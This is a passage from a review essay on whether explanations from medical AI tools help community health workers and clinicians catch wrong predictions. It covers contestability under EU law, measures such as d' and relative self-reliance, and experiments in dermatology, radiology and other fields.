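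Recording disagreements creates a similar problem. If workers note when they overruled an app and why, developers can find the patients for whom it often fails. But the same record also shows, by name and date, who overruled the app. If a district office used it to rank workers by how often they agreed with the app, workers would soon learn to agree even when they thought the app was wrong.

Vota (2026), in *Community Health Workers Are Right to Distrust Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, gives reasons to take this risk seriously. He cites a study in eastern India which found that digital health platforms served state oversight by monitoring CHWs, while collecting little detail about their consultations. He also cites a survey of 38 AI systems used with CHWs in poorer countries. The largest group, over 40%, was chatbots designed to act as always-on supervisors. He wants developers to say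 openly when a tool's main purpose is monitoring, and to design clinical tools that workers feel able to overrule.

Vota's opinion piece argues that CHWs distrust AI for good reasons, but it also cites the pneumonia interviews in Uttar Pradesh, where most workers trusted the app. His point about monitoring applies whether or not workers trust the app, since even those who do may be afraid to record a disagreement with it.

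A record of disagreements is useful only if it isn't used in decisions about pay and discipline and someone replies to it. Getting a reply is hard where many workers share one supervisor or have none.

### Who has a right to contest?

Contestability is the property of a system and its surrounding rules that lets people challenge an output and have the challenge count. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that this is what explainability in medicine should mean. They write about patients, and they think that a bare right to say "I disagree" is worthless without the information needed to make a case. They list 13 pieces of information under four headings, which would let the feverish child's mother ask questions like these:

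| What she could contest | What she might ask |
|---|---|
| Use of data | Did the app know that my child isn't drinking? |
| Bias | Did the developers test it on children from villages like ours? |
| Performance | How often does it miss pneumonia, and what else could this be? |
| Division of labour | Did you decide this, or did the app? Who is responsible? |

An explanation of the prediction gives only a few of the 13 items, mainly the signs behind the result, the alternatives and what would change the conclusion. The rest are mostly facts about how developers built and tested the system. Developers could print these once on a card, which a CHW could also use, so the framework is less demanding than it sounds. Ploug and Holm expect that most patients won't want to contest anything, but say that clinicians should always tell them when AI has contributed advice.

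They contrast this with "contestability by design", an approach other researchers developed for professionals. It calls for systems that let expert users trace how the system reached a decision and record their disagreement with it. This is closer to what a CHW needs, but it assumes the user has the expertise and standing to challenge the system.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the right to contest an automated decision to the person whose data the system processes, which in a clinic means the patient. Some writers, including Okolo and colleagues, describe it as a right for people who use AI. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects, so it generally doesn't apply if an app only advises and a health worker really makes the decision. Where the law allows a solely automated decision, the patient can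 usually ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the result. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* notes that the article doesn't oblige anyone to act on the patient's view.

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision it made about them using certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The health worker is not the affected person, and she may even have to give the explanation on her employer's behalf.

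Article 86 applies only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes emergency triage. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device usually becomes high-risk as a regulated product instead, and Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk for that reason. The rules for high-risk systems have also been delayed, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), until December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for regulated products. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for those who deploy them to interpret the output. This could help a health worker indirectly, but it is a duty on developers and gives her no right to overrule the output.

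These laws don't ordinarily apply to a home visit in Uttar Pradesh or a clinic in Nigeria, where any such right would have to come from national law or the health service's own rules. Even in Europe, neither Article 22 nor Article 86 would stop an employer from disciplining a health worker for overruling an app. A health ministry could provide that protection by stating in the app's instructions that a worker who finds a danger sign should refer the patient whatever the app advises.

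## How can we measure whether an explanation helps people reject wrong predictions?

To measure whether explanations help health workers reject wrong predictions, researchers have to show workers wrong predictions with and without explanations and compare how many they reject. They also have to count the correct predictions that workers reject, because a worker who rejects every prediction will reject all the wrong ones too. Much research has instead reported how much people trusted or liked a system, or how often their final decisions were correct, but all of these measures can rise while workers reject fewer wrong predictions.

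### Trust, satisfaction and comprehension

Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI in the right cases. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does in a particular case. For example, a hurried clinical officer may follow a tool she distrusts because she has no time to do anything else.

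In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who used the underlying evidence tended to give lower ratings, so designing for high ratings could discourage the checking that catches errors.

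Satisfaction has the same weakness. The ASHAs preferred stories that made them less critical. Comprehension is a better measure, because a worker can hardly use an explanation she misreads, but it is not enough. The CHW in the malaria example understood the app's reasons and became more certain of the wrong diagnosis.

People may not read an explanation unless a researcher tests them on it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people online to predict which university students would drop out. In one case, they hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong option, and 87% of participants shown that explanation didn't follow it. The researchers later decided they had hidden the instruction too well. The AI had also agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, which left little reason to read on.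 Still, a comprehension test that makes people study an explanation can't show what they would do with it in ordinary use.

### The four outcomes of advice

An AI output can be right or wrong, and a worker can accept or reject it:

| | Worker accepts | Worker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Good advice used | Good advice lost (under-reliance) |
| AI is wrong | Error accepted (over-reliance) | Error caught |

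In a yes-or-no decision, accepting a correct prediction and rejecting a wrong one both lead to the correct answer. When there are more than two options, a worker may reject a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia and replace it with a wrong diagnosis of a cold. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the four outcomes to separate how much advice people accept from how well they choose which advice to accept.

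Suppose an app advises health workers whether to refer a child, and it is right in 400 of 500 cases. One group of workers sees only the advice, while a similar group sees the same advice with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 400 | 300 | 368 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 400 | 100 | 32 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 100 | 50 | 77 |
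| Wrong outputs rejected, of 100 | 50 | 23 |
| Correct decisions, of 500 | 350 (70%) | 391 (78.2%) |

The workers who saw explanations caught fewer than half as many errors as the other group, but a developer could truthfully report that explanations raised accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. These workers accepted 445 of the 500 outputs, compared with 350 in the other group. Most of the app's outputs are right, so most of the 95 extra outputs they accepted were right too. They gained 68 correct decisions by accepting more right outputs and lost 27 by accepting more wrong ones.

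Workers can improve their accuracy without any judgement by accepting more outputs. If they accepted 89% of outputs at random, they would be correct 73.4% of the time, which beats the group without explanations. If they accepted every output, they would be correct 80% of the time, which beats both groups.

The share of rejections that were justified is also a poor measure, because it rose from 33% (50 of 150) to 42% (23 of 55) even though the workers caught fewer errors.

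With the explanations, the workers accepted 27 more wrong outputs and rejected 68 fewer right ones. The explanations did more harm than good overall if accepting a wrong output is more than about two and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. With plain advice, accuracy was 61.8% and people rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. With the most detailed display, accuracy was 66.9% and people rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice, though this fall in rejections was small enough to be chance.

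### Telling right from wrong, or just accepting more?

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who have to catch an AI system's mistakes. Imagine that each output strikes the worker as more or less believable, and that she accepts it if it passes some threshold. Right outputs seem more believable on average, but the two groups overlap. Her discrimination, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages. Her threshold, written $c$, determines how much she accepts overall:

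$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

$H$ is the share of right outputs she accepts, and $F$ is the share of wrong outputs she accepts. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A $d'$ of zero means she can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. A negative $c$ means she leans towards accepting.

For the 500 cases, the calculation is:

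- Without explanations, $H$ is 0.75 and $F$ is 0.50, so $d' = 0.67 - 0 = 0.67$ and $c = -0.34$.
- With explanations, $H$ is 0.92 and $F$ is 0.77, so $d' = 1.41 - 0.74 = 0.67$ and $c = -1.07$.

The workers' ability to tell correct predictions from wrong ones hardly changed, but they became much more willing to accept the app's predictions. Telling them to trust the app more might have had the same effect.

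This calculation assumes that believability follows two bell curves of equal width. The gap between the two acceptance rates, a cruder measure, shrank from 25 percentage points to 15. That would suggest that discrimination got worse, and neither measure suggests that it improved.

Now suppose that the app is right only half the time and that the workers behave exactly as before. If $p$ is the share of outputs that are right, the share of correct decisions is

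$$pH+(1-p)(1-F)$$

With $p$ at 0.5, accuracy without explanations is 62.5%, and with explanations it falls to 57.5%. The same explanations, with the same effect on the workers, now do harm. The two lines cross where the app is right about 61% of the time. More generally, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, show that accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. Two experiments on one explanation method could therefore reach opposite conclusions just because one used a better model. (Real workers might become more suspicious of an app that was wrong half the time, and then $H$ and $F$ would change too.)

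Papers don't always use $d'$ to measure the same ability. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used it to measure how well people solved a word puzzle, not how well they judged the AI's advice. In a clinic, the equivalent would be measuring how well health workers tell sick children from healthy ones.

### Asking for an answer before the advice

In the 500 cases, "accepted" includes every output that the worker would have agreed with anyway. To find out what the advice changed, researchers can ask for an answer first, show the advice, and then ask again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two measures for this design:

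$$\text{Relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{initially wrong answers changed to correct advice}}{\text{initially wrong answers that met correct advice}}$$

$$\text{Relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{initially right answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{initially right answers that met wrong advice}}$$

Suppose a clinical officer judges 100 cases. In 20 of them, she is wrong at first and the AI is right. She changes her answer in 12 of these, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. In 10 others, she is right at first and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer in 7 of these, so her relative self-reliance is 70%. Ideally both would be 100%.

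Researchers need both numbers because an explanation can improve one and worsen the other, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found for explanations that use examples. A single switching rate would hide this because it counts good and bad switches together. The clinical officer switched in 15 of her 30 disagreements with the AI; 12 of those switches were improvements and 3 were mistakes.

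Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI initially agreed. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whether the person was relying on the AI or on their own judgment. The exclusion matters for health workers because an explanation that mentions an irrelevant cue, such as the clinic's name, might lead a CHW to reconsider a wrong answer she shared with the app, and neither measure would count this.

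Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's result can also change their final answer, because they may stick to what they have already said. Spillner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which designs that make people think first, including this one, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. A study that asks for a first answer may therefore make a tool look safer than it would be in a clinic where the AI's result appears at once.

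The better design depends on when the user sees the tool's output. Kenya's AI Consult comments after the clinical officer has entered a diagnosis and a plan, so a before-and-after study suits it. An ASHA with a jaundice app may have no opinion until the result appears, and if researchers make her guess first, they will measure how firmly she holds a guess. Comparing two groups, as in the 500 cases, makes more sense for her.

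### What a convincing study needs

A study that sets out to show that explanations help workers reject errors should have these features:

- Workers see the same advice with and without the explanation, and chance decides who sees which. If researchers compare explained advice with no advice at all, they can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.
- The errors are ones the tool really makes, or close imitations, and they occur about as often as they do in practice.
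- The participants resemble the people who will use the tool, in training and in what they can check.
- The researchers report results separately for right and wrong advice. For a referral tool, they should also separate false reassurance from unnecessary referrals.

Existing research often falls short on these points. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. Simulation is a particular problem for studies of explanations because researchers who invent an error must also invent the AI's reasons for it, and so decide how easy the error is to spot. In the first round of their study, Spillner and colleagues chose the AI's answer for each case and then devised an explanation to fit it. They used a real model in the second round, but weakened it so that it would make enough mistakes.

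A study that uses a realistic error rate will contain few errors. If a tool is wrong 4% of the time, a worker who judges 25 cases will see one error on average. Even a less accurate tool can leave few cases that test whether people reject wrong predictions. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) collected 736 decisions from 46 physicians, but in only 48 of them was the physician right at first and the AI wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 64.6% of those 48 decisions, a measure called relative self-reliance. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%.

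Researchers can get around this by including more errors than the tool would really make. Schemmer and colleagues used a model with 86% accuracy but selected cases so that half of its advice was wrong. This gives better estimates of how people respond to wrong advice, but the study's overall accuracy is then a poor estimate of accuracy in use. Researchers should recalculate it for the real error rate with the formula above, and allow for the chance that frequent errors make people more wary.

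$d'$ is also hard to estimate from a few cases. If a worker sees four wrong predictions and rejects them all, the formula gives an infinite value. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding half a case to the number rejected and one to the total, which turns four out of four into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. It also recommends combining results from several tests, since one person's score on a handful of wrong predictions is mostly noise.

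### What written cases can show

In most experiments on medical AI, researchers can't wait for a tool to fail on a real patient, so they use written patient cases, called vignettes, and plant errors in the AI's advice. They know the right answer to each case, can give the same case to every worker, and can include a rare and dangerous error without putting anyone at risk. A vignette study with a proper comparison group can show whether an explanation changes how well workers tell correct advice from wrong advice, at least in written cases.

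The planted errors need to resemble real ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a work test in which candidates check an AI's draft. The model refused when the test's designers told it to state a falsehood, so they used code to insert errors after it had replied. They copied common errors in machine-written summaries, such as claims that the source doesn't support. The paper also recommends including surprising statements that are true, because a test containing only errors rewards people for doubting everything. In a medical study, some of the AI's correct advice should also look odd at first.

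The most serious limit of a vignette is that the CHW can't examine the patient. During a home visit, a CHW who doubts an app's prediction can examine the child again, but in a written case she has only the facts the researcher supplied. If an explanation works by prompting her to re-examine the patient, a vignette will probably underestimate its benefit. Researchers could reduce this problem by letting her ask for further findings or by showing her a video of the child breathing.

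In other respects, vignettes probably make both the worker and the explanation look better than they would in practice. A study participant has time to read, may suspect that some of the advice is wrong, and doesn't have to face anxious parents or answer to a supervisor. The ASHA in Rajasthan who knew the risks of closely spaced pregnancies, yet told a caller there were none, would have passed a written test. Vignettes also can't show how often a tool fails on real patients, or whether workers still read its explanations after it has been right nearly every time for six months.

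## Do explanations help people reject wrong predictions in controlled experiments?

Explanations usually make people accept more of an AI system's output, whether it is right or wrong. A few controlled experiments had more encouraging results, but most of those did not measure whether people rejected wrong predictions. None of the experiments below involved CHWs, and some were not medical.

### Lay people judging moles

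*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful experiment for this question, with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

The members of the public judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, half of them of dark skin. The AI classified 10 correctly and 2 incorrectly. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four displays. One showed only the prediction and a confidence score, and the others added a Grad-CAM heatmap, a set of similar images, or reasons written by GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images. The similar images all had the same label as the prediction, so they could only support it.

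People were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in accuracy for each display, in percentage points.

| Display | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, a gain in the "AI right" column means people accepted more right predictions, and a loss in the last column means they accepted more wrong ones. Compared with the plain prediction, the LLM's reasons increased acceptance of right predictions by 4.8 points and of wrong ones by 6.5 points, though the second increase was only just statistically significant. Heatmaps made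 almost no difference.

LLM reasons still gave the best overall accuracy, because the AI was right five times out of six. If people behaved the same way with a worse model, the reasons would do more harm than good once the model was right less than about 58% of the time. That figure comes from counting a missed melanoma and an unnecessary trip to the doctor as equally bad. If missing a melanoma is much worse, the model would have to be more accurate than that for the reasons to be worth showing.

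The LLM rarely invented signs. More often, it cited real melanoma criteria that the photograph showed only partly or unclearly. For one harmless mole that the AI had labelled a melanoma, the LLM wrote that one half did not match the other. A reader who checks will probably find some asymmetry, because few moles are perfectly symmetrical. The rewritten jaundice message has the same weakness. Naming a sign helps a CHW catch an error only if she can tell whether the sign is there.

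### Did vague explanations persuade more?

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article about the study, reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The evidence in the preprint is narrower. Three dermatologists scored every explanation for correctness and usefulness for diagnosis, and Xu and colleagues classed it as low quality if either score was below 3 out of 5. When the AI was right but the explanation was low quality, people who saw LLM reasons did 11.7 points better than those who saw heatmaps and 9.2 points better than those who saw similar images.

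So poor text persuaded people more than poor pictures did, which suggests that lay readers follow an LLM's reasons even when those reasons are poor. The finding doesn't show that vague text persuades more than precise text, and the low-quality group included explanations that were specific but incorrect.

When the AI was wrong, LLM-generated reasons also made people's confidence match their accuracy less well. This matters for a community health worker who decides when to phone her supervisor based on how sure she feels.

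### Were the doctors really resistant?

The primary care physicians had a harder task. Each saw 12 photographs, mostly of four skin conditions, and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each one. The AI was correct in about 79% of cases. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone helped them most (25.8 points) and LLM reasons helped least (17.7 points), though the difference could be due to chance.

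When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors. Zewe likewise reports that incorrect AI assistance did not mislead them.

But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong predictions could lower their accuracy very little. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, or roughly 380 in total. If they were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, they started with a correct diagnosis in about 44 of them, or 11 for each of the four displays. The AI could have turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one only in those cases. In the others, a physician could have replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis without changing her accuracy. A better test would count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer.

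Xu and colleagues also gave this task to 320 medical students, who are a fairer comparison for the physicians than the public is. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. They called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians.

This measure also counts a student as deferential if she rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis but replaces it with a wrong one of her own. The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential members of the public had been less accurate before they saw the AI (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest). People who are bad at a task will be wrong more often on the cases the AI gets wrong, whether or not they defer to it. Weaker users plausibly do defer more, but the definition would produce some of this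 difference by itself.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

People saw the AI's output straight away in half of the experimental conditions and gave their own answer first in the rest. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, says that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first were noticeably more likely to defer to it. In the preprint, showing the AI's output first had the largest effect among physicians who saw LLM reasons, raising the deferential share by 19.0 points. The average rise among the public was 8.4 points, which could have been due to chance.

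The order made almost no difference to final accuracy in either group. The preprint's abstract says that showing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong, but the results in the main text mostly concern the deferential share, which has the problem just described. Xu and colleagues nevertheless call the finding clear evidence for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. I think the result favors this approach but is not clear evidence for it.

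The experiment may also have understated the effect, because everyone who saw the AI's answer first got a second look at each photograph with that answer hidden, which health workers in a busy clinic would seldom get.

### Where a community health worker might fall

The study included no community health workers (CHWs), so we can only infer how explanations would affect them. A CHW has more training than a member of the public and less than a primary care physician, but her general training may matter less than her knowledge of the condition she is assessing. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians use an explanation to check a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form one.

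By that account, the same ASHA could behave like either group. If an app explains that a rash is probably leprosy and she has never learned to recognise leprosy, the explanation is most of what she knows about the case. But if it tells her that a child with an arm measurement of 11.2 centimetres is well nourished, she can compare the measurement with the cut-off she already knows, and no explanation should change her mind. A Kenyan clinical officer who has already entered a diagnosis is in a position closer to the physicians'.

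Lack of experience with AI may make CHWs more like the lay group. Spillner and colleagues split the 283 people in their online study of student drop-out by whether they had experience with AI. When participants were initially right and the AI was wrong, written reasons led those without AI experience to switch to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with experience.

The inexperienced group switched to right advice about as often as to wrong advice (76.7% and 73.3%), so the text persuaded them but didn't help them tell right advice from wrong. Experienced users were harder to persuade in general, and accepted right advice only 51.1% of the time. These results are exploratory and come from small subgroups, and people with AI experience probably differ from the others in other ways too. Still, the inexperienced group may be the closer match for the women in the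 jaundice study, most of whom had never heard of AI.

On the other hand, a CHW is responsible for a real baby and may look more carefully than someone earning a few pounds for an online survey. She can also examine the baby, while Xu and colleagues' participants had only a photograph.

This evidence doesn't support a precise estimate, but it fairly clearly indicates that a community health worker is more likely to resemble the lay group for conditions outside her training.

 

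An inexperienced health worker may also have more to gain from good advice. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), which summarises a review of 45 studies, reports that inexperienced clinicians may gain more from AI than experienced ones, although the studies disagreed.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

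An LLM can show its sources as well as its reasons, and a source looks like evidence from outside the model. Chanda and colleagues tested showing sources with CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease using passages it retrieves from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

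Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the physicians' resistance to wrong answers varied greatly with how they had rated the citations. When physicians were right at first and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought none of the passages supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought at least one did.

The researchers did not randomise the citations, so the gap does not show that citations caused physicians to give in. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those it had already partly convinced may have been readier to call a passage supportive. Harder questions could also have produced more convincing passages and made physicians less certain. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, and some of the rise in accuracy may have come from thinking about each question twice. The gap is too large to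 dismiss as chance, but 48 decisions are too few to estimate its size precisely.

The physicians had good reason to take the citations seriously. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supporting passage, compared with 65.8% when they did not. Physicians who were wrong at first adopted CORA's right answer in 76.9% of cases when a citation appeared to support it and 34.0% when none did. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without answering the question. Any tool that shows a CHW lines from a treatment guideline could have the same problem, and she may find it harder than a dermatologist to notice that the lines don't quite apply.

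### Step-by-step reasons and lists of alternatives

The best case for LLM explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists typed a diagnosis for each case and were randomly assigned to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

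Radiologists who saw an LLM's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the LLM's errors.

Their figures on wrong diagnoses don't support that conclusion. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning. With the plain output, they followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was accurate. The reasoning worked better with correct diagnoses, which radiologists followed in more than 90% of cases.

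The step-by-step group also received better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason in steps and in 15 when it gave the plain output. That one extra case could account for up to 5 points of the group's 7.2-point advantage. The advantage remained significant after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but not when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. That restriction also removed many of the cases where the advice could have mattered.

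Radiologists accepted errors most often with the ranked list, following a wrong first diagnosis 63.3% or 80.0% of the time, depending on the accuracy of the explanation. This counts somewhat against the idea that a worker needs to know why the answer is pneumonia and not malaria. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. The formats were wrong about different cases, so the comparison is rough, but designers should not assume that a list of alternatives encourages doubt.

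### More agreement without better judgement

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues separates the effect of explanations from the effect of other details on the screen. The participants were adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or assessed a used car. Half of them saw written reasons with the AI's advice. Those who saw reasons followed right advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those who did not. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those who saw no reasons.

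Accuracy therefore rose a little, and the small drop in overriding could easily be due to chance. The signal detection measure of discrimination, $d'$, rose from about 0.27 to 0.35. The researchers found no reliable sign that explanations affected people's responses to right and wrong advice differently. Their experiment rules out a large improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad, but it could have missed a small one.

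Some participants also saw the AI's separate predictions from the photographs and from the car's specifications. This made them worse at catching errors: they overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for people who saw only the combined prediction. They took agreement between the two separate predictions as proof that the AI was right, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right equally often whether the two agreed or not. Disagreement between the two did not change participants' decisions.

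A clinic app might use a similar display to show a CHW that a child's symptoms and the sound of the cough both point to pneumonia. This could be useful in a well-built tool, but the developer would have to check that results are more reliable when the two agree.

Explanations may also draw attention away from what a worker should check. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 16 nurses and shift planners as they considered AI suggestions for changing a staff rota. Each person saw six suggestions with a brief reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. With reasons, the typical share of time spent looking at the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the rota fell from 71.2% to 63.5%.

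Rollwagen and colleagues interpret this as a reduced need to check the rota by eye, but it could also mean that participants had more text to read. Participants still spent most of their time on the rota, and they accepted almost the same number of suggestions with reasons (4.50) as without (4.44). The study did not measure whether they missed more bad suggestions, so explanations may replace checking, but the study doesn't establish this. For a CHW, the equivalent would be spending more time reading the screen and less time looking at the baby.

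### When the explanation reveals the problem

Reliance on an irrelevant cue, such as the name of a clinic, should be the easiest error for an explanation to expose. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reported that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without them.

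Some of the predictions came from systematically biased models. The explanations, which marked regions of the patient's image, clearly showed that these models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models seriously reduced the clinicians' accuracy, and the explanations did not help them regain it.

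This is one of the most discouraging results for explainable AI, because the explanations contained the clue and trained clinicians did not use it. The format may be partly to blame. A clinician who sees a coloured patch over a bone still has to work out that the model is reacting to the patient's age. A sentence such as "This result depends mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better. But a written explanation would have to be faithful to include that sentence, and LLM explanations often omit factors that influenced the output.

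*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, each judged 80 chest X-rays. For every X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time. Each participant judged 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

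Participants' accuracy across all the X-rays was similar with the four displays. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only the written explanation did 6.2 points worse than those who saw a heatmap and 7.3 points worse than those who saw both. Participants liked the text best and the heatmaps least. On average, they judged the AI with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

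Text misled these participants even though they had medical training, which is another reason to be cautious about the physicians' apparent resistance in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Kayser and colleagues asked people whether a suggested finding was present, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion counted as a mistake.

The study's most useful finding is that the effect of an explanation depended on its accuracy. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the AI was wrong and its explanation was poor, the explanation could help people notice the error. But a wrong diagnosis can also come with a mostly accurate explanation, such as one that correctly describes a shadow on the lung. In those cases, people who read the explanation were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw no explanation.

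When explanations were good for right answers and poor for wrong ones, showing text and a heatmap together beat every other display by 4.5 to 7.1 points. Explanations can therefore help people reject wrong predictions, provided the explanations are visibly worse when the AI is wrong. A developer could test for this before giving a tool to health workers. Fluent LLMs may well fail this test, because their explanations tend to read equally well whether the answer is right or wrong.

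### The favourable results

Several studies report that explanations helped, and it matters what each of them measured.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared plain AI support with AI support plus explanations for 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and harmless moles they identified correctly, rose from 79.9% with plain support to 82.7% with explanations. This measure does not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so the dermatologists may have improved by accepting more right predictions rather than by rejecting wrong ones. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

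*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* makes a similar claim in its title, but the experiment used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. It can show that explanations helped people accept good advice, which is useful to know for workers who reject too much of it, but it did not test whether explanations help people reject wrong advice.

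*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* addresses the question more directly. Participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, before and after seeing the AI's prediction. Their confidence rose more with explanations than without when the AI was right (0.409 compared with 0.296), and fell more when it was wrong (0.154 compared with 0.056). This pattern would be expected if explanations helped people judge the AI's output. But the uncertainty was large, and accuracy followed similar trends with and without explanations, so a larger study is needed to test the result.

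Reviews suggest that explanations typically have a small benefit. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis that covers more than medicine, found that people did better with explained AI than with no AI, but only slightly better than with AI that gave no explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself.

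The pattern is similar in medical imaging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap could have been due to chance.

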